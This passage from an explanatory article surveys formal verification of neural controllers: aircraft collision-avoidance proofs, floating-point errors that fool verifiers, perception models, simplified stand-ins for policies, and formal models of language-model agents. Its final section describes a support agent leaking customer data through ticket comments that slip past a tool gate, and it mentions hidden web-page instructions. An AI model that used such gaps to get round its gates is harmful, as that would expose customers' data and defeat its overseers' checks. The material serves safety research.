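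One of their examples is a car approaching another car that drives at a constant speed. Engineers first prove a rule about safe gaps that doesn't depend on any network. If the gap is large enough now, and the controller chooses an acceleration the rule permits, the gap will still be large enough at the next decision. By induction, a car that starts with a safe gap and always follows the rule never crashes. The verifier then only has to show that the network chooses a permitted acceleration in every state with a safe gap.

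The rule is nonlinear because braking distance grows with the square of speed, but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. The new method approximates the rule with linear conditions and passes them to an existing verifier. It then checks any counterexamples against the original rule to rule out false alarms caused by the approximation.

Teuber and colleagues applied this to networks from a related system that advises pilots to climb or descend. For intruders in level flight, they analysed eight networks, one for each possible previous advisory other than "clear of conflict". They proved the networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" safe in about 20 minutes each. The other six were unsafe, with between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of dangerous inputs. In one example, the system tells the pilot to climb and then to descend, and the aircraft nearly collide six seconds after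 the second instruction.

The two proofs also leave out cases where the network wrongly advises "clear of conflict". A partial search with climbing or descending intruders found faults in these two networks as well.

### Faster tools and a table of known errors

The proof for "do not climb" needed the exact check at the end because the straight-line approximation had produced false alarms. But exact checks can be slow, and Marzari and colleagues compared their running times with those of approximate tools in a 2026 survey. On one of the original ACAS Xu properties, many tools took a similar time. On policies for tasks such as balancing a pole or landing a simulated spacecraft, tools based on bound propagation outperformed exact solvers as the number of questions grew.

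The difference was much larger for finding all the inputs that lead to an unsafe decision. For the vertical advisory system, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while three approximate methods took 0.3 to 12.8 seconds and found slightly more than 90% of the unsafe region. This may be enough to guide further training, but a safeguard that covered only those inputs would leave almost a tenth of the unsafe region unprotected. These comparisons all concern single decisions. According to Marzari and colleagues, there are still no standard benchmarks for checks over many steps.

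Christensen and colleagues accept that the networks make mistakes and correct them with a second, smaller table, which lists every grid point where a network disagrees with the original table. The system checks the second table first and uses the network only if the current state is not in it. In simplified open-source versions of the horizontal and vertical systems, the networks were right for at least 97% of the data, and the second table covered the rest. For the horizontal system, this reduced storage by a factor of almost 1,000. The full systems have up to 10,000 times as many states, so their savings may differ.

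The combined system matches the original table at every grid point, but this does not show what a network does between grid points, where most real encounters lie. An earlier version of the method checked whole regions instead of points, but only for aircraft at the same altitude and fixed speeds. Even a perfect match would not prove that the aircraft avoid each other, because the table itself can be wrong. Teuber and colleagues note that an earlier formal analysis had found the original ACAS X proposal unsafe.

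## Exact arithmetic and idealised sensors (2020 to 2026)

Bak and Tran analysed how the ACAS Xu networks and the aircraft interact over time, but they assumed perfect sensors. Most network verifiers assume exact arithmetic. They treat a network as a formula over real numbers, which a computer can only approximate. Either assumption can hide unsafe behaviour, even in a check of the whole control loop.

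### Sums that depend on their order

Computers usually store a network's numbers in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. The common 32-bit version can store every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, but not 16,777,217. This affects even a sum of three numbers, 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴:

- (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0, because the computer rounds 2²⁴ + 1 back to 2²⁴.
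- (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 1, which is correct.

The 64-bit format keeps more digits and gives 1 in both orders, but it has the same problem at 2⁵³. The result therefore depends on both order and precision.

Each node in a network adds up many products, often hundreds. Graphics processors split these sums among parallel units, and the order of addition can depend on the hardware, the software library and even how many inputs the computer processes at once. Two computers can therefore get different outputs from the same network and input. The differences are usually tiny, but a verifier's verdict sometimes depends on a tiny margin.

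Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, were the first to exploit this systematically. They trained two image classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for small colour photographs, to resist small changes to the pixels. They used MIPVerify, an exact verifier, to prove for particular images that no change within a fixed limit would alter the classification. They then adjusted the brightness of images until the verifier could only just prove this, and searched within the limit for a changed image that the running network misclassified.

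They tried 32 images on each of two classifiers, with five standard ways of computing the network, for 320 cases in total. In 82 of them, they found a misclassified image that the verifier had ruled out. One fast method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82, and the other four for between 8 and 18 each. An engineer who switches to a faster method after verification may therefore make the verifier's true verdict false.

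Bound propagation was less vulnerable to rounding errors. CROWN, a verifier of this type, proved 29 of the 32 original digit images robust but none of the borderline versions. The ranges it calculates are wider than necessary, and here the extra width left room for those errors. Jia and Rinard had to build a network specifically to get a wrong verdict from CROWN.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

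Some verifiers guard against their own rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that this is not enough. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the output the network would produce in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if its bounds contain every output the deployed network can produce.

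In the three-number sum, a verifier that adds in the second order makes no rounding errors and returns 1. This is correct for real numbers, but a deployed network that adds in the first order outputs 0. If the verifier also uses the first order, it cannot store 2²⁴ + 1, so it continues with the range from 2²⁴ to 2²⁴ + 2. Its final range, 0 to 2, contains both results. Szász and colleagues proved that such ranges cover the deployed output if the verifier follows the same order, precision and rounding rules as the deployed network, but there is no such guarantee if the order can vary.

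To test existing verifiers, researchers took a published digit classifier and built five versions that behave differently in deployment. Every version was 98.11% accurate when it behaved normally. Four of the five also misbehaved in at least one tested computing environment, where their accuracy fell to 0.11%. The behaviour of two versions depends on numerical precision, and that of the other three depends on the order of addition. The researchers ran the order-sensitive versions in eight environments, covering every combination of two software libraries, CPUs or GPUs, and batches of one or ten images. For two of these versions, changing only the batch size was sometimes enough to switch between normal and wrong behaviour.

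They then tested the networks with eight verifiers, including MIPVerify and several bound-propagation tools, in ten configurations, using 100 images per network. A configuration passed only if it never certified an image as robust.

| Network | Environments where it misbehaved | Configurations that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive to precision | One of two precisions | 10 of 10 |
| Sensitive to order, easy to detect | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
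| Sensitive to order, harder | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Sensitive to order, hardest | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

Every verifier failed at least two of the tests. Szász and colleagues attribute the four passes on the harder network to luck, since those verifiers may have used wider ranges or a different order of addition. The failures on the hardest network are weaker evidence than the others because it goes wrong only under rare orders of addition. None of the eight environments used such an order, so the certificates were correct for every deployment the team tried. For the precision-sensitive networks and the harder order-sensitive one, verifiers certified images that the network got wrong when it ran.

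### Networks that nobody built to deceive

Jia and Rinard's main experiment used ordinary networks but unusual images. Each image's brightness was within about one part in ten million of the point where the verifier could no longer prove robustness, and images from normal use will rarely be that close. In the hardest case where their search succeeded, the correct class was ahead by only 0.00032 before the final small changes.

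A proof with a comfortable margin is much less fragile. Suppose a verifier proves that the score of a safe action always leads by at least 0.01, and that rounding can change the lead by at most 0.0001. The proof then holds for the deployed network as well. But the rounding bound also needs a proof, which has to cover every order of addition that the deployed network might use. Jia and Rinard warn against verifying a slightly larger limit and hoping that the difference absorbs the errors, because a network's weights can magnify them. People who accept networks from outside suppliers have the most reason to worry, since a supplier could deliberately hide behaviour from the verifier.

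One solution is to fix the order and precision of the deployed network's arithmetic and make the verifier follow them exactly. Szász and colleagues expect practically sound verifiers to need strong assumptions of this kind, but they do not offer such a verifier. The proof would no longer apply if a change to the hardware or software library affected the arithmetic.

Another repair restricts all weights and intermediate values to multiples of fixed steps. If the steps are large enough, rounding to the nearest multiple removes the accumulated error, and every implementation gives the same output. In 2020, Jia and Rinard noted that researchers had done much less work on training and verifying these networks than ordinary ones. Exact arithmetic throughout would also work, but they expected it to be slow and knew of no deep-learning library that offered it.

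For networks with few inputs, a verifier could run the network on every rounded input, as Bak and Tran did, but on the aircraft's own hardware and software. If that hardware and software always gave the same output for the same input, the proof would apply to the arithmetic the aircraft uses.

### A network that draws the runway

The ACAS Xu networks receive five numbers, but a colour image of 200 by 360 pixels contains 216,000, and no formula describes all the images a real scene can produce. Verifiers therefore replace the camera with something simpler. Two teams did this for experimental systems that use a camera to keep a taxiing aircraft near the centre line.

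In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Katz, Corso and colleagues replaced the camera with a generator, a neural network that produces images. They trained it on 10,000 images from a flight simulator. Its inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, the aircraft's heading, and two numbers between −1 and 1 that represent whatever else changes the picture, such as where the aircraft is relative to the dashes of the centre line.

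The team connected the generator's output to the steering network's input to form a single network with four inputs. They divided the possible positions and headings into a 128 × 128 grid of 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier calculated the range of steering angles that the combined network could output, and the team worked out which cells the aircraft could enter next. They proved that an aircraft that starts on the runway, heading within 10 degrees of straight, reaches a small region near the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there.

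This proof covers only images that the generator can produce. All the training images came from one 200-metre stretch of runway, and the team left other weather and times of day to future work. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) lists two further simplifications that made the check feasible: the team shrank the images to 8 by 16 greyscale pixels and replaced their original generator with a smaller network that approximates it.

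They also restricted the two extra numbers to between −0.8 and 0.8, because the generator often produced flawed images near the ends of the range. This removes 36% of the possible combinations. Leaving out unrealistic images is reasonable, but the proof no longer covers any realistic images that only the removed combinations produce.

Katz and colleagues measured what the generator misses by calculating how far each training image is from the nearest image the generator can produce. This showed that an alternative generator drew only the gaps between the dashes, so a proof using it would have left out every view of a dash. But the measure cannot detect conditions that are missing from the training data. If no training image shows a wet runway, a generator can score perfectly without producing one.

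### A table of errors

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, replaced both the camera and the network that interprets its images. They studied TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. They counted how often the network mistook each true state for another on 11,108 images. The table shows the results for heading.

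| True heading | Images | Read as left | Read as straight | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

The formal model draws the estimate at random, using the percentages in the row for the aircraft's true state, and the controller steers according to that estimate. A probabilistic model checker calculates how likely the aircraft is to leave the taxiway or turn more than 35 degrees within a given number of steps. Checking 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second because the model's size does not depend on the network's size.

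The percentages are estimates. For instance, the network never classified a left heading as right in 2,101 images, so the model assigns this error a probability of zero. By the 3/N rule for errors never seen in N trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.14%. The team used a second tool to calculate confidence intervals for the final probabilities, but the tool could not get past four steps within two hours, and it also left out errors that never occurred in the data.

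An average can hide variation within a row too. Suppose a detector misses 1% of obstacles at 50 metres and 9% at 60, and the table gives 5% for the whole band. The model then underestimates the risk for a car that takes most of its pictures near 60 metres. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, point out that a verifier could approve an unsafe system if it ignores this variation or the limited data behind the estimates. They replace each probability with an interval that allows for both, and prove that the resulting model is conservative with high probability. In tests on an automatic braking system in a driving simulator, their estimates were conservative, unlike those of simpler methods.

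### Errors that persist

The taxiing model draws a new estimate at every step, independently of earlier errors. On a real taxiway, a shadow that causes an error in one frame will probably still be there in the next. According to the table, the network classifies a rightward heading as straight 37.7% of the time. The probability of five such errors in a row is about 0.8% if they are independent, but 37.7% if each comes from something that stays in view for all five frames.

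The effect is larger when errors are rare. Suppose a car's detector misses an obstacle in 1% of frames, and the car brakes too late if the detector misses three frames in a row. With independent errors, the probability for any three consecutive frames is:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or one in a million

Now suppose that after a miss, the detector has a 90% chance of missing the next frame as well:

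0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0081, or 0.81%

This is 8,100 times as likely, although the average miss rate is still 1%. The misses now come in bursts averaging ten frames, about one in every 1,000 frames. A table of average error rates would be identical for the two detectors.

Engineers often reduce detector errors with a filter that reports an obstacle if the detector saw it in at least two of the last three frames. This works well when errors are independent but hardly helps when they come in bursts of consecutive frames.

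| | Independent misses | Misses in bursts |
|---|---|---|
| Average miss rate | 1% | 1% |
| Misses all of three given frames | 0.0001% | 0.81% |
| Miss rate after the two-of-three filter | 0.03% | 0.99% |
| At least one miss in 100 frames | 63% | 10% |

Assuming independence can also overstate the risk, as the last row shows. If a single miss were enough to cause a crash, the detector with bursts would be safer, because its misses fall in fewer runs. An engineer therefore cannot correct for the assumption without knowing which pattern of errors is dangerous.

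*Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (Cleaveland, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2021) includes some of this dependence in a model of emergency braking. In the model, the probability of detecting an obstacle depends on its distance, in bands of 10 metres, and on the detector's last three results. The team estimated these probabilities from 180,500 simulated images. They also simulated 300 complete approaches with a two-of-three filter, starting 160 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second, and the car crashed in 20.

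A memory of three frames captures short bursts of misses but not conditions that last a whole trip. If fog blinds the detector on one trip in 100 and the detector works perfectly on the other 99, the average miss rate is again 1%. The model would also have to record whether there is fog. Otherwise, it allows a trip to start with misses and later switch to detections, which never happens on the foggy trips.

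### Limits that hold for a whole run

The remaining way to replace a camera is to assume that the error in its estimates never exceeds a fixed limit. The verifier checks every sequence of errors within that limit, including persistent errors, but someone has to choose the limit. TaxiNet's average errors are 1.185 metres and 7.86 degrees, on a taxiway where the aircraft may stray at most 8 metres from the centre line. A valid limit must be larger than the average error, and one that covers every possible image may be too large for the verifier to prove anything.

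Conformal prediction, a statistical method, gives an error limit that holds with a chosen probability. Suppose engineers record the largest error in each of 999 runs and take the 950th smallest as the limit. If the next run comes from the same conditions, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The error therefore stays within the limit throughout that run with a probability of at least 95%. This holds however strongly the errors within a run depend on each other, because each run contributes only its largest error.

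A single error limit for all situations can be looser than necessary in some of them, because a network may be accurate on a straight road and poor near corners. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) divide the possible states into regions and calculate a limit for each. They split the permitted 5% chance that a limit fails among the regions, so that all the limits hold together with at least 95% probability. A verifier then calculates everywhere the system could go if the errors stay within these limits. They compared this with an earlier method whose limits vary with time instead of state.

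One test used a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to climb a hill and finds its position from blurred images. With seven regions, the calculated ranges of possible states were about 21% smaller in total than the best result with time-based limits. The check took 256 hours instead of 48 because the verifier has to consider several cases whenever the car could be in more than one region. The other test used a one-tenth-scale model racing car that takes a corner using laser distance readings. With the new limits, the verifier proved that the car stays about 21 centimetres from the walls, compared with 20 for the earlier method.

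A 95% guarantee allows the errors to exceed the limits in one run out of 20, though that does not always lead to an accident. Reducing this to one run in a million would take at least 999,999 recorded runs, even with a single limit for all states. The guarantee also depends on conditions staying the same as in the recorded runs. Geng and colleagues trained the hill-climbing car's network on clear images and tested it on blurred ones, but they also used blurred images to calculate the limits. The limits therefore cover a kind of blur that was absent from the network's training images, but they would not cover a kind that was also absent from the recorded runs.

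## Replacing a learned policy with a smaller stand-in (2018 to 2026)

Verifiers can simplify the policy as well as its sensors. A model checker needs states and possible steps, but a neural network is a long calculation. Since 2018 researchers have built smaller stand-ins that behave like the network and checked those instead. A proof about a stand-in applies to the network only if the stand-in allows every decision the network can make.

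### A decision tree trained by imitation

A decision tree chooses an action through a series of simple comparisons, such as "is the ball's horizontal position below 12?". Solvers handle these comparisons much more easily than a network's weighted sums. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, a method that trains a tree to imitate a network:

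1. It runs the network in the first round, and the latest tree in later rounds, and records the states that come up.
2. It labels each state with the action the network would choose there.
3. It draws a training sample that favours states where a wrong action would be costly.
4. It trains a new tree on this sample, repeats the process, and keeps the best tree.

Running the tree itself matters because one unusual move can take it to states that the network never visits, and it needs training data for those too. Favouring the states where a wrong move does the most harm keeps the tree small. For the video game Pong, VIPER produced a tree of 769 nodes that played perfectly, while an older method that treats all states alike needed 7,967.

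Bastani and colleagues also built a simplified Pong in which a paddle must keep a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. The network and a 31-node tree both played perfectly in tests. A solver then checked the tree over up to 40 steps, long enough for the ball to come down and bounce back up. Every later descent starts from a situation the check also covers, so a proof would hold for games of any length.

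The solver found a counterexample instead. If the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. The original network did not fail in this case, but Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether it fails in others. They corrected the tree by adding one comparison at the top, and the solver proved in under five seconds that the new tree never loses, though this proof does not cover the network.

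### Agreement on 99.9% of decisions

An imitating tree usually adds some behaviours and drops others, so neither verdict carries over to the network. High agreement helps less than it seems to. Suppose a warehouse robot's tree matches its network on 99.9% of decisions, and disagreements are independent. The probability that they agree on 1,000 decisions in a row is:

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The tree and the network thus have a 63% chance of disagreeing at least once. A proof that the tree never causes a collision covers the network's run only until they first disagree. After that, the network may take the robot into states that the tree never reaches.

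Raising agreement to 99.995% cuts the chance of a disagreement in a run to about 5%. By the 3/N rule, engineers would need about 60,000 sampled decisions with no disagreements to establish a rate that high. Disagreements that come in bursts, like the detector errors in the previous section, would affect fewer runs.

The agreement rate also does not account for how much each decision matters. Bastani and colleagues give an example in which the best policy walks left along a corridor and turns off just before the end to collect a prize. One imitator copies every step except the turn and gets nothing. Another walks right, differs from the best policy almost everywhere, and collects a prize nearly as large.

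### Deploying the tree

Engineers can avoid the problem by running the tree instead of the network on the robot. The proof then applies to the policy that makes the decisions, even if the tree imitates the network poorly.

In simple games, the trees get perfect scores, as the networks do. On a harder task, making a simulated two-legged "half-cheetah" run, Bastani and colleagues needed a tree with 9,757 nodes. It scored 4,014, about 4% lower than the network's 4,189, and they report no safety proof for it.

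Making a tree deeper does not always close such a gap. *MoËT* (2019) found depths beyond which VIPER's trees stopped improving. On two tasks, swinging up a jointed arm and landing a simulated spacecraft, it got better results by combining several trees. VIPER's trees are also larger than their performance requires, according to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023). *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people cannot follow the decisions of a very deep tree by hand.

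The original Pong network takes images as input, but the tree takes a short list of numbers, such as the ball's position and speed. A robot that runs the tree needs another program to extract those numbers from its camera images, and the proof doesn't cover that program's errors.

### Asking the policy in every reachable state

A program can avoid imitation errors by asking the network itself. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, do this for policies that choose their actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the current state. Their program starts from the initial state of an environment model, asks the network for its action probabilities, adds every state that could come next, and repeats this until no new states appear. The probability of a step from s to t is:

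P(s, t) = Σₐ π(a | s) × P(s, a, t)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, and P(s, a, t) is the probability that this action leads to state t. If the policy chooses to go up with probability 0.3, and going up leads to t with probability 0.2, this action contributes 0.06 to the probability of moving from s to t.

The result is a Markov chain, a model in which probabilities alone determine each step. It contains exactly the runs that the network can produce in the environment model, so a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" for the chain also holds for the network there. Because the program runs the network itself, the chain also reflects the network's rounding errors, provided the deployed computer rounds the same way.

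An earlier shortcut was to assume that the policy always takes its most likely action. Gross and Spieker compared this with modelling all possible actions in a simplified version of Crazy Climber, a game in which a climber must avoid falling objects. With the shortcut, the model had 8,192 states and a collision probability of 0. With all possible actions, it had 40,960 states and a collision probability of 1. The property has no time limit, so even a rare mistake can become certain if the climber has endless chances to make it. The shortcut gave the right probabilities in two other games, but nothing in its output distinguishes those games from Crazy Climber.

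The program only needs the network's outputs, so the network's size hardly matters. The number of states does matter, but in all four tests, the chain produced by restricting the model to the policy's behaviour had as many states as the full environment model. A likely reason is that these networks give almost every action some probability.

### Grouping states by what the policy does

Predicate abstraction, which groups states that agree on a chosen set of true-or-false statements, can shrink the environment and the policy together. *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) developed this approach for neural policies. The smaller model has a step from one group to another if, in some state in the first group, the network chooses an action that can lead from there to the second. Every run of the network therefore has a counterpart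 in the smaller model, so if the smaller model is safe, the network is too.

A solver finds the smaller model's steps by analysing one decision at a time, so it needs only one copy of the network, whereas bounded model checking needs several. However, the smaller model may contain runs that are impossible in the original system. These runs can cause false alarms, some of which come from the network's choices.

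For example, suppose a network sends a warehouse robot from a junction to a distant shelf if its battery level is at least 5, and otherwise back to its charger. If the abstraction groups levels 1 to 9 together, the smaller model contains a run in which the robot arrives at the junction with level 4, continues to the shelf and runs out of charge. This run is physically possible, but the network would send the robot back to its charger.

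The 2022 version relied on people to supply the predicates. In 2023, Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann automated this step in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*. When their program finds a false alarm like the one above, it looks in the same group for a state where the network does continue, say level 6. It then adds the predicate "level below 6", which separates the two states. Level 5 is still in a group with level 4, so another round may follow. They proved that for finite systems the process eventually ends with a proof or a real counterexample.

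The tests covered 27 policies for stacking blocks, solving sliding puzzles and delivering packages by truck. Each network had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. Within 12 hours per policy, the program proved 14 safe and found real faults in 6, leaving 7 undecided. The established model checker nuXmv proved none of them safe, although it found some of the faults faster. Larger networks took much longer to check. For one task with four blocks, increasing the neurons per layer from 16 to 64 raised the time from six minutes to seven hours.

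These tests treated random events as nondeterministic, so a policy counted as unsafe even if failure was extremely unlikely. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extended the method to calculate upper and lower bounds on the probability of failure. The extended method produced useful bounds in the paper's experiments, where standard probabilistic model checkers were ineffective.

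### A state machine extracted from a recurrent network

The three methods so far assume a policy that uses only its current input, so they do not cover recurrent policies. Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020), in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, replace a recurrent policy's memory with a small number of memory nodes. Their program works as follows:

1. It adds a component to the network that compresses the memory to a few values, each of which is −1, 0 or 1. With B values there are at most 3ᴮ nodes.
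2. It simulates runs and records how the node changes after each observation and action.
3. It builds a state machine from these records, combines it with the environment model, and passes the result to a model checker.
4. If the check fails, it looks at the states responsible. If the machine chooses almost at random there, the program retrains the network with more data. Otherwise it allows more memory nodes.

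In a small example of why the number of nodes matters, an agent sees the same colour in three different places and must reach a goal with a probability of at least 90%. A machine with one node that always goes up succeeds a third of the time. With two nodes, the machine can alternate between up and down, which meets the requirement.

The proof applies to the machine, which Carr and colleagues present as the finished policy, and not to the network. They report that their machines come within 2% of the best possible results. This is roughly true for four of the six mazes and grids where a conventional solver found a near-optimal policy. On the other two, the machine's expected cost was 9% and 10% higher.

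The table shows the largest or slowest case that each method's experiments handled.

| Stand-in | Network or stand-in | Environment | Time | "Safe" applies to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating tree | Tree with 31 nodes | Simplified Pong, five real-valued quantities | Under 5 seconds | The tree |
| Markov chain | Network with 1,024 neurons | 40,960 states | 22 minutes | The network |
| Predicate abstraction | Network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons | 3 × 3 sliding puzzle, 362,880 arrangements plus costs | 11.7 hours | The network |
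| Extracted state machine | Machine with 9 memory nodes | 160,000 states | 2.3 hours | The machine |

All these proofs also depend on a model of the environment, and building one may be harder than simplifying the policy. Bastani and colleagues could not prove that their tree for the original Pong never loses, because they had no model of how the game works. They could prove only that small changes to certain inputs would not change the tree's action. Marzari and colleagues point out that most methods assume known or well-approximated dynamics, while real environments differ from their models and change over time.

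A model built from recorded runs also leaves out any event missing from those runs. *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (Le, Shefin and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines model checking with a targeted search for failures that the model may have missed.

### What a memoryless stand-in hides

Suppose a robot with a recurrent policy stops whenever a person blocks its path. In training, anything that stood still for long was a cardboard figure that the robot could safely push aside, so the network learned to wait for 20 decisions and then drive on, even though the camera shows the same picture throughout.

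Suppose an engineer trains a decision tree on pairs of pictures and the network's actions. For the picture of a person standing in the way, the data contain "stop" 20 times for every "drive", so the tree always stops. It agrees with the network on 20 of 21 of these decisions, and a model checker correctly proves that the tree never drives into a person. But the network drives into a person whenever somebody stands in the way for long enough.

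More training data would not help, because the tree's inputs do not include how long the robot has waited. Querying the network in every state does not work either, because its output depends on its memory as well as the state, which is why Gross and Spieker exclude such policies. An extracted state machine could represent the delay, but a deterministic one would need 21 memory nodes, and the largest machine that Carr and colleagues extracted had 16.

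A verifier could instead add the network's memory to the state. If the memory holds 64 numbers and the verifier rounds each to one of three values, there are 3⁶⁴, or about 3 × 10³⁰, possible memories for every state of the environment. Most of these may never occur in a real run, but a verifier using the usual over-approximations cannot determine which ones do, so it raises false alarms. Marzari and colleagues add that even with a perfect test for whether a memory can occur, describing exactly which memories lead to unsafe actions would be computationally intractable.

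### Transformer policies

Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, use a mechanism called attention to calculate how much weight to give each earlier input. They have no fixed-size memory to compress, and the history grows with every step. Even with seven possible observations and a limit of 20 steps, there are 7²⁰, or about 8 × 10¹⁶, full histories.

Attention is also hard for solvers to handle because it uses exponentials and multiplies calculated values together, so they cannot split it into linear cases as Reluplex does with the ACAS Xu networks. In their 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues list one formal tool for transformers, which checks how robust single decisions are to small input changes. They do not consider it ready for learned policies, and they describe verifying transformer policies over time as an open problem.

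### Proofs based on how a network works

A different approach keeps the transformer and uses knowledge of how it works internally to shorten the proof. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which algorithm a network's weights implement. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) turned such explanations into proofs about 151 tiny transformers. Each had one layer with a single attention component and had to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63.

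The team found that the models give more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and then copy the number that gets the most attention. They used this explanation to calculate a minimum accuracy over all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. Where the explanation did not specify part of the model, they assumed the worst values that part could have, so a poor explanation weakens the guarantee but does not make it false.

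| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy, average of 151 models | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% (the true accuracy) | 2⁴⁷ |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.31% | 2²⁵ |
| Also use the attention pattern | 70.2% | 2²¹ |

The proof in the second row works because a model that is right on certain simpler inputs must also be right on the more varied inputs built from the same numbers. It needs about four million times fewer operations than running the model on every input. But a guarantee of 95.31% accuracy allows for about 787,000 errors, while the models make about 13,000 on average. A guarantee of average accuracy also doesn't show that a model is right on any particular dangerous input.

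The short proofs could not be made tighter because small errors added up in the error bound. The team replaced several of the model's weight matrices with simpler ones, each almost the same as the original. In the real model, the differences mostly don't reinforce each other, but the team had no short argument for why. The proof therefore had to assume the worst combination, which made the error bound orders of magnitude larger than the actual error and the accuracy guarantee worthless.

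For example, if 100 independent errors are each either +0.01 or −0.01, their sum is typically about 0.1, but a proof that cannot use their independence has to allow for a sum of 1. Gross and colleagues expect the same problem in larger networks, because there may be no short explanation of why errors do not build up across many layers. They also found no computationally efficient way to bound the part of the model that copies the chosen number.

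*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites later work on compact proofs by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). It presents the method mainly as a way to judge explanations, since more faithful explanations give tighter bounds and shorter proofs. To address accumulating errors, Gross and colleagues suggest estimating how errors typically combine instead of assuming the worst case. That might work for larger models, but the resulting figure would no longer be a proven minimum.

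## Formal models of language-model agents (2025 and 2026)

Nobody can yet verify how a transformer behaves over many decisions, so verifiers usually leave the network out of their formal models of language-model agents. Such an agent is a program that sends a task to a language model, carries out the action given in the model's output, adds the result to the conversation and repeats this until the task ends. Most actions are tool calls, such as looking up an order or sending an e-mail. The tools and the program that runs them are ordinary software, which verifiers can describe much more precisely than a network.

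### From conversations to facts

An agent's full state would contain the task, the whole conversation, any stored notes and all the data the tools can change. The text alone has more possible values than any checker could list. Verifiers therefore use predicate abstraction, which keeps only a few true-or-false facts, such as *authenticated* (the customer has proved who they are). They write the rules in terms of these facts and the names of the tools.

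A verifier can model the language model as a nondeterministic choice and check every tool call the agent could make at each step. A proof then holds whatever the language model outputs, even if hidden instructions on a web page have influenced that output. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) cover one such system, AgentVerify, in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies. Alternatively, the verifier can use recorded runs to estimate how likely each step is.

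Consider a support agent for an online shop with four tools. It can check a customer's identity, read the customer's record, send an e-mail and comment on the support ticket. A gate, which is an ordinary program between the language model and the tools, refuses some of the calls. The formal model has two facts, *authenticated* and *has_data*. The second becomes true when the agent reads a record and stays true for the rest of the ticket. The rule against e-mailing customer data is:

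G ¬(has_data ∧ send_email)

| Authenticated | Has data | Calls that the gate allows |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Check identity, send e-mail, comment |
| Yes | No | Check identity, send e-mail, comment, read record |
| Yes | Yes | Check identity, comment, read record |

The gate blocks the agent from reading a record before authentication, so the agent cannot have data without authentication. This leaves three states for the checker to examine. The agent has data in only one of them, and in that state the gate blocks it from sending e-mail. The rule holds for runs of any length.

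Now a courier writes on a ticket that a customer's house is hard to find. The agent reads the customer's record and puts the address and phone number in a comment. The ticket software e-mails every comment to everyone who follows the ticket, including an outside supplier. Customer data has therefore left the company by e-mail, although the agent never called the e-mail tool.

The formal model contains this run. Commenting leads from the third state back to itself, and no fact in that state records that data has left the company. The abstraction therefore merges harmless comments with comments that leak data. Merging them is acceptable for checking a rule about the e-mail tool, but not for checking the rule the shop cares about, that customer data stays inside the company.

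The verifier can add a fact that becomes true whenever an agent with data writes a comment. The checker then reports a violation, and the gate can refuse all such comments, but this also stops the agent from writing "your parcel will arrive on Tuesday" after looking up the order. To allow that comment, the gate has to assess what a text reveals, even if the agent has paraphrased or translated the data. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) treats such a check as a detector with a false-alarm rate and a miss rate, where reducing one generally increases the other. The repair also covers only comments, although search queries, file names and calendar invitations can carry an address too.

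### Checking the workflow graph

Some developers lay out an agent's work in advance as a graph. Its nodes are steps, such as a call to the language model, a tool call or a review by a person, and its edges show which steps can follow which. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that extracts this graph from code written for any of four common agent frameworks. The graph serves as the model, so developers don't have to write one by hand as NASA's group did for the Remote Agent.

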